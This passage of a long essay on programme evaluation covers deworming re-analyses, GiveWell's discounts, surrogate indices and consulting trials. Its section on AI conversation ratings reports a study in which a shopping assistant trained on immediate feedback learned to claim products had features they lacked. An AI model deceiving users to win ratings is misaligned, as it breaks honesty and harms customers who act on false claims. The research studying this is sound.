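| Total effect on treated pupils | +7.5 (±5.3) | +3.9 (±6.3) |

The effect found by simply comparing schools became slightly stronger. The total effect fell by half because it includes the spillover estimate, which had changed sign and become very imprecise. The results still showed a fall in worm infections and no effect on exams.

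The original team accepted the corrections but argued in *Deworming externalities and schooling impacts in Kenya* (Hicks, Kremer and Miguel, 2015) that the new total should leave out schools 3 to 6 km away. The corrected data showed no clear fall in infections at that distance, so there is little reason to expect attendance to change there, and including those schools mainly adds noise. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after seeing that the original method no longer gave a significant result. It is safer to rely on the comparison between treatment and control schools and treat the spillovers to other schools as uncertain.

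In a companion paper, Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015) tested whether even that comparison held under the methods epidemiologists normally use. When they analysed each year separately and gave every school equal weight, attendance was 5.5 percentage points higher in treatment schools in the first year (95 per cent interval −1.5 to 12.4) and 2.2 points higher in the second (−4.0 to 8.3). Using data on individual pupils, they estimated that treatment multiplied the odds of attending by 1.48 in the first year and 1.23 in the second. But when they pooled the years, the estimate was 1.82, with an interval of only 1.74 to 1.91.

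The combined estimate is well above both of its parts, which is odd. Davey and colleagues think this is partly because Group 2 was a control group in 1998 and a treatment group in 1999. Pooling the years adds a before-and-after comparison of those schools, and attendance was changing for other reasons. They also found that attendance was related to the number of observations fieldworkers made at a school. This relationship differed between treatment and control schools, and nobody could explain it. They therefore trust the separate yearly estimates more than the combined one.

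Hicks and colleagues replied that Davey and colleagues had counted Group 2 as treated from January 1999, although deworming there began in March. They also objected that splitting the data reduces statistical power and that the weighting was unusual. They ran 32 versions of the analysis and found a significant increase in attendance in every one.

They were right about the start date, but it explains little. When Davey and colleagues dropped the disputed observations, the second-year difference rose only from 2.2 to 3.6 points and still could have been zero. The 32 versions don't answer the main objection, because all of them pool the two years. Still, both yearly estimates are positive, so attendance probably rose in the treatment schools, though it is hard to say by how much.

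Whether the tablets were responsible is less clear. Davey and colleagues argue that, without an improvement in anaemia or weight, the cause could have been the health lessons, a placebo effect or pupils' and teachers' awareness that researchers were watching. The cause matters much more to a government that plans to buy only the drugs than to one that plans to copy the whole programme.

The coding error does not carry over to the earnings results, which Hamory and colleagues calculated from new data. Their main problem is imprecision.

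### Open data and pre-analysis plans

Because Miguel and Kremer shared their data and code, the two sides could narrow their dispute from the study's overall quality to a few specific choices, such as whether to pool the years. Outsiders could rerun the analysis and judge those choices. But sharing data cannot replace records that nobody kept. Davey and colleagues had no protocol from 1998, so they could not find out how fieldworkers had chosen their visiting days or why they had missed some schools.

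Hamory and colleagues registered a pre-analysis plan before they looked at the data from the 20-year survey. It set out their methods and named two main outcomes, consumption per person and yearly earnings. Their abstract reports the 14 per cent gain in consumption alongside a 13 per cent gain in hourly earnings, which was not a main outcome. Yearly earnings rose by only 6.5 per cent, with zero well inside the confidence interval. The paper gives all these figures, but readers need the plan to know which ones to weigh most.

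In the plan, Hamory and colleagues also wrote that they expected the age gap to be minimal by the 20-year survey, since the younger pupils would have finished school. It turned out to be very large. They had planned the comparison by age, and the result holds after a correction for testing several outcomes, so the gap is not just the product of a search through subgroups. But they came up with their explanations for it afterwards, and those need testing on other data.

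Publishing a plan doesn't prevent every argument. The London team had published one too, but Hicks and colleagues saw the pooled analysis as the culmination of that plan and complained that the team had played it down.

### What other deworming trials add

During this dispute, reviewers were also pooling results from other trials. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, and the Campbell Collaboration, which does the same for social policy, both found no average effect of mass deworming on nutrition or education. Kevin Croke and colleagues, including Kremer and Miguel, pooled more of the data and found a significant gain in weight.

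The two sides' estimates of the average weight gain from deworming are now almost the same. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a paper on treating neglected tropical diseases, reports an estimate of 0.11 kg (−0.01 to 0.24) from Cochrane's 2019 review and 0.13 kg (0.03 to 0.24) from the rival analysis. Cochrane's interval just includes zero while the rival's just excludes it, which is a poor reason to reach opposite conclusions about policy.

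These averages include many children who had no worms to begin with. *Should the WHO withdraw support for mass deworming?*, by the team behind the rival analysis, calculates an implied gain of 0.3 kg per infected child and estimates that deworming adds over 35 times as much weight per dollar as school meals. At that cost, even a small and uncertain benefit may be worth paying for. But weight gains are weak evidence about adult income, and long-run trials elsewhere have not supplied better evidence. Croke and Atun (2019), in *The long run impact of early childhood deworming on numeracy and literacy*, followed up a separate trial in Uganda but studied literacy and numeracy rather than earnings.

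### How GiveWell discounts the result

GiveWell has recommended deworming charities since 2011 despite doubting much of the evidence. When the re-analyses came out, GiveWell (2015) replied that it already weighed those doubts against the low cost in its cost-effectiveness model. *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (Cohen, 2023) explains how GiveWell does this.

The Kenyan surveys together suggest that deworming raised income and consumption by about 10.9 per cent. From what is known about health, schooling and the other channels, GiveWell would have expected about 1 per cent. It then moves a little way from its expectation towards the trial's figure and settles on about 1.4 per cent. The calculation is informal, but it amounts to:

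estimate = prior + w × (trial result − prior)

1.4 = 1 + w × (10.9 − 1)

This gives the trial a weight w of about 0.04 and leaves about 0.96 for what GiveWell would have believed without it. GiveWell expresses the result as a "replicability adjustment", which multiplies the trial's figure by 0.13.

A second adjustment accounts for children elsewhere having fewer worms than those in Busia, where floods probably worsened infections in 1998. This adjustment has averaged about 0.12 for one charity, Deworm the World. The table applies these figures to an adult who would otherwise earn a hypothetical $1,000 a year.

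| Step | Multiply by | Extra income per year |
|---|---|---|
| Result from the Kenyan surveys | | $109 |
| Doubt about whether the result is real | 0.13 | $14.20 |
| Fewer worms than in Busia | 0.12 | $1.70 |
| Gains may fade over time | 0.90 | $1.53 |

GiveWell assumes that the gains start eight years after treatment and last for 40 years. At its 4 per cent discount rate, $1.53 a year over that period is worth about $22 at the time of treatment. The drugs for 2.4 years cost less than $2.50. So deworming can look worthwhile even after GiveWell cuts the measured effect by more than 98 per cent.

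GiveWell added the last row of the table after criticism from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing. In *Deworming and decay*, the institute pointed out that the measured benefits shrank from one survey to the next. Extending that decline would put many of the deworming charities below GiveWell's bar, which was ten times the cost-effectiveness of giving poor people cash.

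The decline is large in percentage terms but very small in dollars. The gain in yearly earnings was $87, $83 and $85 in the three surveys, but the control group's earnings rose from $330 to $2,133, so the gain fell from 26 per cent of their earnings to 4 per cent. Part of that rise came from a change in the questions, because the ten-year survey had left out farm profits. For this and other reasons, Cohen gives the decline half weight and arrives at a reduction of 10 per cent. GiveWell can't just use the dollar figures, because it values percentage gains, on the grounds that an extra $85 means more to a poorer person.

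The choice of prior matters more. If GiveWell had expected a gain of 2 per cent instead of 1 and given the trial the same weight, its estimate would have been about 2.4 per cent, two-thirds higher. A new trial is also unlikely to settle the matter where worms are less common. GiveWell expects a gain there of about 0.17 per cent, while the Kenyan estimate for consumption has a margin of error of about 14 per cent in either direction. Researchers would need a trial several thousand times as large to detect an effect that small.

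## Welfare-to-work and preschool: predicting late outcomes from early ones

Researchers waited two decades to see how deworming affected the incomes of Kenya's pupils, but governments usually have to decide much sooner. Education trials typically report a small gain in test scores, while people want to know, as a World Bank blog post points out, whether the children will find better jobs and be less likely to be poor as adults. The test score is a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of a later one. Medical researchers have long used surrogates, such as tumour size as a guide to survival.

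Trials often produce conflicting early measurements, which evaluators have tended to weigh by judgement. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the weights from past data.

### How the surrogate index works

The method combines two datasets. The new trial records who was offered the programme and how they were doing soon afterwards, but their late outcomes are still years away. An older dataset includes both early measurements and late outcomes for other people, though it need not record who took part in any programme.

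Write S for the early measurements, X for what is known about each person beforehand, and Y for the late outcome. From the older data, the analyst estimates the average late outcome of people with a given background and a given early record:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst then calculates it for everyone in the new trial and compares the two arms:

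estimated effect = average of μ(S, X) among those offered the programme − average of μ(S, X) among the controls

Suppose a county is testing a job programme and wants to know its effect on earnings in year five (the figures here are invented). In records from other counties, year-five earnings average $12,000 plus $2,000 for each quarter worked in year one, plus 50 cents for each dollar earned that year.

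| | Offered the programme | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters worked in year one | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Earnings in year one | $9,000 | $7,800 | $1,200 |
| Predicted earnings in year five | $21,300 | $19,700 | $1,600 |

The county can report an estimated gain of $1,600 after one year instead of waiting five. With a simple formula like this one, it multiplies the programme's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight and adds the results: 0.5 × $2,000 + $1,200 × 0.50 = $1,600.

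The estimate is right if three assumptions hold. The first is random assignment, or at least unconfoundedness, and a lottery takes care of it.

Surrogacy is harder to satisfy. It requires that, once we know someone's background and early record, knowing whether they were offered the programme doesn't improve our prediction of their late outcome. The condition fails if the programme rushes people into dead-end jobs. If participants end up earning $1,000 less in year five than other people with the same first-year record, the true effect is $600.

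Comparability means that the same early record leads to the same average late outcome in the older data as in the trial. If the older data come from a boom, when a quarter of work led to a better career than it does now, the $2,000 weight is too high. At a true weight of $1,000, the effect would be $1,100. But if everyone in the new county earns $500 less than the formula predicts, the error doesn't change the estimated effect, because it is the same in both arms and cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

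Using several surrogates makes surrogacy more plausible. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on an online ad may predict purchases well when the ad is informative, but a clickbait ad attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would reveal some of the difference. An analyst with only the two datasets still can't test the assumptions, because nobody in them has both a known programme status and a known late outcome.

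### Nine years of data from California

Athey and colleagues checked the index by repeating LaLonde's test with a long-running trial of Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. MDRC, which had also run the National Supported Work trial, randomised recipients in six counties in the late 1980s. Riverside County urged people to take any job they could find, while other counties emphasised training more.

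In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme group and 1,040 in the control group. Over the 36 quarters after assignment, the programme raised average quarterly earnings by $249 and the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The effect was large at first and then shrank.

Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's later outcomes and built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. Their surrogates were quarterly employment, earnings and welfare receipt. The table shows how the estimated effect on average employment over nine years varies with the number of quarters of Riverside data they used. The middle column gives the estimate assuming that the average effect so far continues.

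| Quarters of early data | Early effect assumed to continue | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Trial result after 36 quarters | 6.4 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, very close to the trial's result. Assuming that the early effect would continue gave an estimate nearly twice the trial's result, and this method needed more than 25 quarters of data to come reasonably close. The index also predicted earnings well, with an estimate of $239 after six quarters.

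The six-quarter estimate for employment has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, half that of the trial's own estimate. (The abstract gives a smaller reduction, 35 per cent.) The prediction can be more precise than an estimate from the real outcomes because people's working lives change in many ways that have nothing to do with the programme, and the index leaves out the changes it can't predict from the early record. But the margin of error is correct only if surrogacy and comparability hold.

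Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could check both assumptions. With one quarter of data, surrogacy clearly failed, because people in the programme went on to work 5.2 points more than controls with the same early record. With six quarters, this gap fell to 0.4 points and could easily have been chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters of data. People in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same record, a gap too large to put down to chance. The estimate probably held up because much of that gap was common to the programme and control groups.

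They also calculated the range of effects consistent with the six-quarter data when each assumption was dropped. The range was −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy and −7.6 to +19.4 without comparability, so the estimate's precision comes almost entirely from the assumptions.

GAIN was also a fairly easy test because the outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, and the six quarters in the index made up a sixth of that period. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, used the same programme but tried to predict employment in the ninth year alone, which is harder. They used between 16 and 32 quarters of early data, and their estimates came closer to the truth as they added more. An official who needs to know whether the gains last may therefore have to wait much longer than 18 months.

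An official also could not have known in advance that six quarters would be enough. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-run results, so that evaluators of the next job programme could choose one of them. This is sensible for programmes much like GAIN, but surrogate estimates have been less exact elsewhere. Across nine long-running trials in development economics, they fell short of positive long-run effects by about 0.05 standard deviations on average.

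### Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme

An error of that size might not change a decision. A preschool trial in Tennessee is more troubling because its early results pointed in the wrong direction.

Tennessee offers a free year of pre-kindergarten to four-year-olds from low-income families. Some schools had more applicants than places, so researchers at Vanderbilt University could run a trial of 2,990 children, comparing those randomly assigned an offer of a place with those who were not. At the end of the year, children who had attended were ahead on tests of early reading, language and maths, but the other children caught up in kindergarten. *Effects of a Statewide Pre-Kindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior Through Sixth Grade* (Durkin, Lipsey, Farran and Wiesen, 2022) found that children assigned to the programme then scored lower than the control group on state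 tests from third to sixth grade. The gap was largest in sixth grade, when the children were about twelve. Children assigned to the programme also had more disciplinary infractions and worse attendance.

The early gain is less certain than the later loss because the researchers could give the early tests only to the roughly 1,100 children whose parents agreed, while the later results come from state records covering most of the sample. Still, the early gain was to be expected. Most evaluations of public pre-kindergarten have found that it improves cognitive skills by the end of the programme or soon after, according to *A Quasi-Experimental Study of the Effects of Pre-Kindergarten Education on Pediatric Asthma*.

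Children who know more at five tend to do better at twelve, so an analyst using the surrogate index would have predicted a lasting benefit. That prediction had the wrong sign, so surrogacy must have failed. If it had held, two children with the same background and the same score at five would have had equal prospects whether or not they attended the programme. Since the programme raised scores, it could then have done harm only if children with higher scores at five generally did worse later, which is the opposite of what usually happens. A failure of comparability could have made the predicted gain too large or too small, but it could have turned a gain into a loss only if the same implausible pattern held.

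Early test scores could have failed as a surrogate for later outcomes in at least two ways. The classes may have drilled children in letters and numbers that the others soon learned anyway. Five-year-olds who know the alphabet usually have parents who read to them and will help with homework for years, and teaching the alphabet in class doesn't provide that support at home. That would explain why the gain disappeared, but for it to become a deficit, the programme must have harmed something the early tests missed, such as the children's behaviour or their attitude to school. Measuring behaviour at five might have given a warning, if the harm was already visible. The trial did not establish which explanation is right.

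Early gains do not necessarily turn into losses in other states. *Measuring impact of New Mexico prekindergarten on standardized test scores* notes that the effects of state programmes vary with factors such as curriculum, teacher training and class size. But Tennessee's officials could not have told from the first year's scores that their programme's gains would turn into losses.

### The surrogate paradox

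Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a surrogate predicts the wrong direction for the long-run effect. Tennessee's programme is an example, if sixth-grade results are the outcome of interest. It probably affected children in ways the tests didn't measure, but the paradox can arise even when a programme affects the long-run outcome only through the surrogate.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a video-streaming service that uses hours watched as a surrogate for keeping subscribers. People with more free time both watch more and cancel less, so past data exaggerate how much an extra hour of viewing does to keep someone subscribed.

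Randomising the new feature does not solve this. Two people might each watch five hours a week, one with a feature that encourages viewing and one without it. The person who needed the feature to reach five hours probably has less free time, and so is more likely to cancel. Surrogacy fails because people with the same viewing hours differ in how likely they are to cancel, depending on whether they got the feature.

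Usually this just makes the predicted benefit too large. The sign can flip when a feature affects different people differently, as in this invented example with 1,000 subscribers:

| | 800 loyal subscribers | 200 wavering subscribers | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in weekly viewing per person | +1 hour | −0.5 hours | +0.7 hours |
| Cancellations without the feature | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Cancellations with the feature | 6 | 70 | 76 |

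Average viewing rises, so the index predicts fewer cancellations. But the loyal subscribers were unlikely to cancel anyway, and the feature causes some of the others to cancel.

### How often reversals happen on online platforms

The largest online platforms run over 10,000 experiments a year, so they are a good place to find out how common such reversals are. Most of these experiments last between a few days and three months, although the companies care about results over quarters or years. Specialists convened by Sigerson and colleagues in 2026 largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 95 per cent of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite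 direction.

The specialists also agreed that the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the same outcome, is often hard to improve on. This is compatible with GAIN, where the same approach gave nearly double the true effect, because the platforms mostly judge a surrogate by whether it leads to the right decision. The simple estimate in GAIN correctly showed that the programme increased employment and was wrong only about how much. A company deciding whether to launch a free feature may need to know only whether the effect is positive, but a government weighing a programme against its cost also needs to know how large it is.

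The reversals that do occur mostly involve changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing experiments. Sigerson and colleagues give several examples involving content quality.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook weakened its quality filters for a random group of users | Activity up after one month, with about 0.4% more items viewed | Activity down after two years |
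| Facebook sent users only relevant notifications | Time on the site fell | Time on the site was higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |

In the first Facebook experiment, most of the effect came from switching off the filters against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to show ads. People click on both right away but take much longer to decide that Facebook isn't worth visiting. Something similar happened when Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. They searched more at first, because they had to rephrase their queries, but gradually came back less often.

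The evidence that reversals are rare is limited. Netflix compared results at two weeks and two months, and a reversal like Facebook's could easily take longer. The 95 per cent agreement would also be less impressive if most of the 200 experiments showed nothing worth launching at either date. Companies choose which experiments to continue, and they tend to stop those with very large effects, good or bad. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, but they think published examples exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories.

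Their most useful finding for other fields may be that a surrogate works only for experiments of the same kind. An index learned from changes to notifications can badly mispredict the effects of changes to ranking, and it can stop working once people try to raise the index itself. One participant gave the example of engagement on day seven, which might predict engagement on day sixty until a team raises it by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

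### Methods for confounded surrogates

A company that has run many long experiments can avoid the free-time problem by using their results instead of ordinary user records. Each experiment changed viewing at random, so the changes were unrelated to users' free time. If experiments that increased viewing also reduced cancellations, the size of that relationship shows how much viewing itself affects cancellations.

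Most experiments barely change anything. By chance, one arm may contain slightly more people with free time, who both watch more and cancel less, and over many small experiments these chance differences recreate the misleading link. Bibaut and colleagues address this by splitting each experiment's users at random and measuring viewing in one part and cancellations in the other, so that the same chance difference can't affect both. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends this to more flexible prediction rules. To use this method, a company needs at least as many long experiments as it has surrogates, and few companies have enough.

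Governments rarely have any such collection. Instead, *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) proposes using extra measurements that reflect the hidden trait. In a job-training study where the hidden trait is ability or motivation, these could be a test taken before the course and a survey of participants' confidence afterwards. When tested on Job Corps, an American training programme, the method came close to the trial's results where the standard index was biased. The extra measurements must meet strict conditions; for example, the test must not itself affect who does well early on. The method still assumes that the programme works only through the surrogates, so it would not have helped in Tennessee if the harm came through something nobody measured.

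Lal and colleagues deal with the simpler problem of surrogates that are noisy measures of what matters, such as clicks as a sign of satisfaction. Noise makes the index understate the effect, and averaging over more measurements reduces the error. In their simplest case, with k equally noisy measurements, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

k × signal variance / (k × signal variance + noise variance)

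If signal and noise are equally large, one measurement recovers half the effect, and nine recover 90 per cent if their errors are independent. Nine satisfaction questions would not help much if the same flattering answer raised the scores on all of them.

### Ratings at the end of an AI conversation

AI companies often ask users to rate an answer right after they read it. If the answer was advice, the rating is a surrogate for how things turn out after the user acts on it. Companies also optimize for this surrogate, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training models, rewards the responses that people prefer. Ratings have the same weakness as clicks on Facebook, since people can enjoy an answer now and discover only later that it was bad.

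In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model learns from immediate ratings. Their main experiment used a shopping assistant. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three options or buys nothing. The assistant can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask. A purchase that lacks the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable option.

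Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave the feedback. In one version, it judged the assistant right after the conversation. In the other, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it judged the assistant only after making its choice and seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution.

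With immediate feedback, Llama-2's average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' average score for their purchases fell to −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight, the rating was only 0.41 but the purchase score rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3 with 200 people recruited online, 100 for each version. Participants rated the assistant twice, before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

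| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

Someone choosing between the two assistants by the first row would have seen no real difference and might have picked the worse one. In surrogate-index terms, the training method changed the outcome without changing the surrogate, so surrogacy failed. Training on the rating also seems to have made it less informative. Higher immediate ratings went with better purchases among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, but had no detectable relationship with purchase quality among people who used the other one.

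Simulated hindsight helps even when the simulation is imperfect. When Llama-2 simulated the outcomes itself, the purchase score was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues argue that this is because the simulation does not depend on what the assistant told the customer. Exaggeration can raise a customer's hopes, but it doesn't change how well the television performs in the simulation.

These experiments are good evidence that immediate ratings can fail badly, but much weaker evidence that simulated hindsight would improve advice about careers or health. The human participants chose from fixed questions, read answers written in advance and bought imaginary products. All the feedback used in training came from a model. Most importantly, the outcome was a fact about the product that the researchers already knew. To simulate how a bookkeeper will be doing five years after retraining as an electrician,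 a model would have to predict her earnings from the little known today. The surrogate index tries to solve the same problem, and the simulation would need to be checked against real outcomes in the same way.

Sigerson and colleagues concluded that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments, and this applies to ratings too. An AI company could randomly assign users to two versions of its model, collect ratings immediately, and ask users a year later what they did and how it went. Researchers have already begun comparing people's mood after a chat with their later well-being. If the better-rated version also led to better outcomes in several such randomized experiments, ratings would be a reasonable guide for similar questions and similar models. The company would have to repeat the check after training a model on those ratings, because the training could make them stop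 predicting outcomes.

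## Business consulting in India, Ghana and Mexico: trials of human advice

In 2008 economists began three trials in India, Ghana and Mexico in which consultants worked with randomly chosen business owners. These owners mainly received advice, whereas people in the trials described so far received a job, a tablet or a place in a preschool.

Advice has no effect unless someone follows it, so an evaluator has more questions to answer. Was the advice sound, meaning that the adviser had good reason at the time to expect it to help? Did the owners follow it? Did following it help, and did the change last? The answers differed a lot between the three countries.

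### Weaving plants near Mumbai

The Indian trial covered 17 family-owned cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. They averaged about 270 employees, which placed them among the largest 1 per cent of Indian manufacturers, but their factory floors were often dirty and disorganised. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, 19 per cent of the factory workforce checked and mended flawed cloth.

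Nicholas Bloom of Stanford University and his colleagues hired an international consultancy to work at 20 of the firms' 28 plants. The consultants first spent about 15 days at each plant over a month, then gave the owners an analysis of the plant's performance and a list of recommendations. The six control firms got only this diagnosis. At the 11 treatment firms, the consultants helped managers carry out the recommendations for another four months, again spending about 15 days a month at each plant. Afterwards both groups received a day or two of light advice each month in return for supplying data.

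The consultants recommended 38 practices, all standard in American, European and Japanese factories. The practices covered factory operations, quality, inventory, staff and orders, and included keeping the floor tidy, servicing looms before they broke down and linking pay to performance. Many plants already had useful information but did little with it. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018) that 93 per cent of the treatment plants recorded quality defects, but only 29 per cent monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard system for acting on them.

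By August 2010, the share of the 38 practices in use had risen by 38 percentage points at the treatment plants and by 12 at the control plants. Average use did not change at more than 100 other plants in the area, so the diagnosis probably caused most of the control plants' increase. Recommendations alone therefore produced about a third as much change as recommendations with four months of help.

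The treatment plants cut quality defects by roughly half, held less inventory and produced 9.4 per cent more than the control plants. Their total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) rose by 16.6 per cent within a year. The researchers estimated from these changes that profits rose by about $325,000 per plant per year, a 130 per cent one-year return on the market price of the consulting. The control plants had also received a diagnosis and acted on some of it, so the comparison probably understates the gain over no consulting at all.

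### How 17 firms could be enough

Seventeen firms is a very small sample, but the firms made similar products in the same area, which reduced unrelated differences between them. The researchers also collected weekly production data from the plants' own records, so one bad week had little influence on a plant's average.

More weeks of data don't make up for having few firms, though. If one owner is unusually capable, his ability will affect every week of data from his plant. Bloom and colleagues therefore treated observations from the same firm as related when they calculated margins of error.

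They also used permutation tests, which do not require a large sample. There are 12,376 ways to choose 11 firms out of 17. If the consulting made no difference, each firm would have had the same results whichever group it was in. An analyst can therefore relabel the firms in all 12,376 ways, calculate the gap between the "treatment" and "control" firms each time, and count how many gaps are at least as large as the real one. The real gap is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if no more than 618 of them are.

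This makes it unlikely that the large gaps in the Indian trial were luck. But it doesn't make the estimates precise, and 17 weaving firms can't show how the same consultants would do in another industry.

### The return visit

The researchers went back with the same consulting partners in January 2017, about nine years after the consulting began. All 17 firms agreed to take part, although one was closing because its owner had died. The table shows the average share of the 38 practices that firms were using.

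| Plants | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment (diagnosis and four months of help) | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control (diagnosis only) | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The treatment plants had lost 40 per cent of their gain and the control plants about two-thirds of theirs. The research team and the consultants had predicted worse before the visit. Two of the researchers had worked at a global consulting firm where the common view was that such changes last about three years.

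Bloom and colleagues say the gap between the two groups stayed constant, based on regression estimates of 20.6 points in 2011 and 19.7 in 2017. However, the averages in the table suggest that it narrowed from 20 points to 14. The regression adjusts for the plants' starting scores, but those differed by only 3 points, too little to explain the discrepancy. It is safer to conclude only that a substantial gap remained.

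Of the 38 practices, 14 survived in every plant that adopted them, including recording defects by type, clearing out old stock and preventive maintenance. The plants were most likely to drop routines that took up managers' time every day, such as meetings about defects, and wall displays of written procedures. Practices that had been common before the trial also lasted better than unusual ones.

After 2011 the treatment plants dropped about 17 per cent of the practices on the list. Directors and managers blamed more than half of these losses on the arrival of a new plant manager. Treatment plants that had changed managers did lose more practices than those that had not, which supports this explanation, although departed managers are easy to blame and the researchers could not trace any to ask them. Other practices lapsed because directors had less time for the plant or decided the practice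 wasn't worth the effort.

Directors also copied practices to their firms' other plants, where the consultants had not worked. By 2017 those plants used 47 per cent of the practices on the list, about the same as the plants that had received the help. Control firms that adopted new practices had mostly copied them from firms outside the trial, and none said that it had learned from a treatment firm. There is therefore little sign of the kind of spillover that complicated the deworming trial.

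The evidence on long-run performance is thinner. The researchers could not afford to extract output data again, so they counted looms per employee. This is a reasonable proxy, since workers spend much of their time dealing with looms that have stopped, and fewer breakdowns let each worker mind more of them. By 2017 treatment firms had 51 per cent more looms per employee relative to the control firms. A 2011 survey of 113 firms suggested that a 1 per cent rise in looms per employee goes with a rise of about 0.73 per cent in output per employee. Applied to the gap in logarithms, this gives:

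exp(0.412 × 0.734) = 1.35

The result is an estimated productivity advantage of 35 per cent. Like a surrogate index, this estimate depends on a relationship observed in other firms, which may not hold in firms where consultants have changed the methods.

The estimated advantage grew even as the plants dropped practices, although the growth could be chance. The dropped practices may have been useless, or the consulting may have started a process of learning that continued. Treatment firms also later hired more consultants of their own and adopted marketing practices that the trial had never covered. These changes resulted from the original offer, so they are part of its long-run effect, but they mean that the effect can't be attributed to the 38 practices alone.

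### Tailors in Accra

The advice in Ghana went to much smaller businesses. *Consulting and Capital Experiments with Microenterprise Tailors in Ghana* (Karlan, Knight and Udry, 2014) studied 160 tailors and seamstresses in Accra who had at most five workers. About half received a year of visits from consultants at Ernst & Young, a global accounting firm. A separate lottery gave about half of the 160 a grant of 200 cedis ($133), so some received both.

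The consultants taught the tailors to keep records, work out the profit on each garment and treat customers better. Some lessons were simple rules, such as buying a second wallet for the business's money. At the start, only 17 per cent of the tailors kept any written financial records. Some tailors were reluctant to make time, and the average tailor spent just ten hours with a consultant over the year.

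People who have been taught to calculate profit may report a different figure even if their business has not changed. For one round of the survey, fieldworkers therefore visited each tailor every other day and recorded sales and spending.

The tailors took the advice, but their profits did not rise on average. At some point, each treatment group had lower profits than the control group. The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business support, reports no effect on revenue, hours worked or employment either. In the long run, the tailors who had worked with consultants went back to their old practices.

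Karlan and colleagues think the tailors were experimenting. Owners don't know whether they have the talent to run a larger or more sophisticated business until they try. The consultants encouraged them to try, and most found it unprofitable and stopped. If so, abandoning the advice was sensible. Another possibility is that ten hours was too little for the new habits to stick or raise profits. The results don't show which explanation is right. Karlan and colleagues acknowledge that they expected a different outcome when they designed the study.

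Two seamstresses who received both the grant and the consulting, whom the researchers call Sarah and Jess, show how misleading a success story can be. Sarah began making clothes to sell from stock, sewed labels with her phone number into them and hired a second employee. Her profits rose from 90 cedis in December 2008 to 333 two years later. Jess gave up keeping records and was hardly working by the end, yet her profits rose from 30 cedis to 80. The average control tailor's profits rose by 109 cedis over the same period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly make Jess look like a success. J-PAL's *Consulting and Capital Experiments with Microenterprise Tailors in Ghana* adds that it was hard to tell in advance which tailors would benefit.

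The tailors nevertheless said they were satisfied. They would pay an average of 5.9 cedis an hour for more time with the same consultants, but only 2.8 for the same training from someone else. Karlan and colleagues call this a puzzle and suggest that the tailors liked their consultants personally or hoped that praise would bring more free help. An evaluator who relied on client satisfaction would have reached the wrong conclusion about profits. Satisfaction was also misleading in Liang and colleagues' test of AI shopping assistants.

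### Small firms in Puebla

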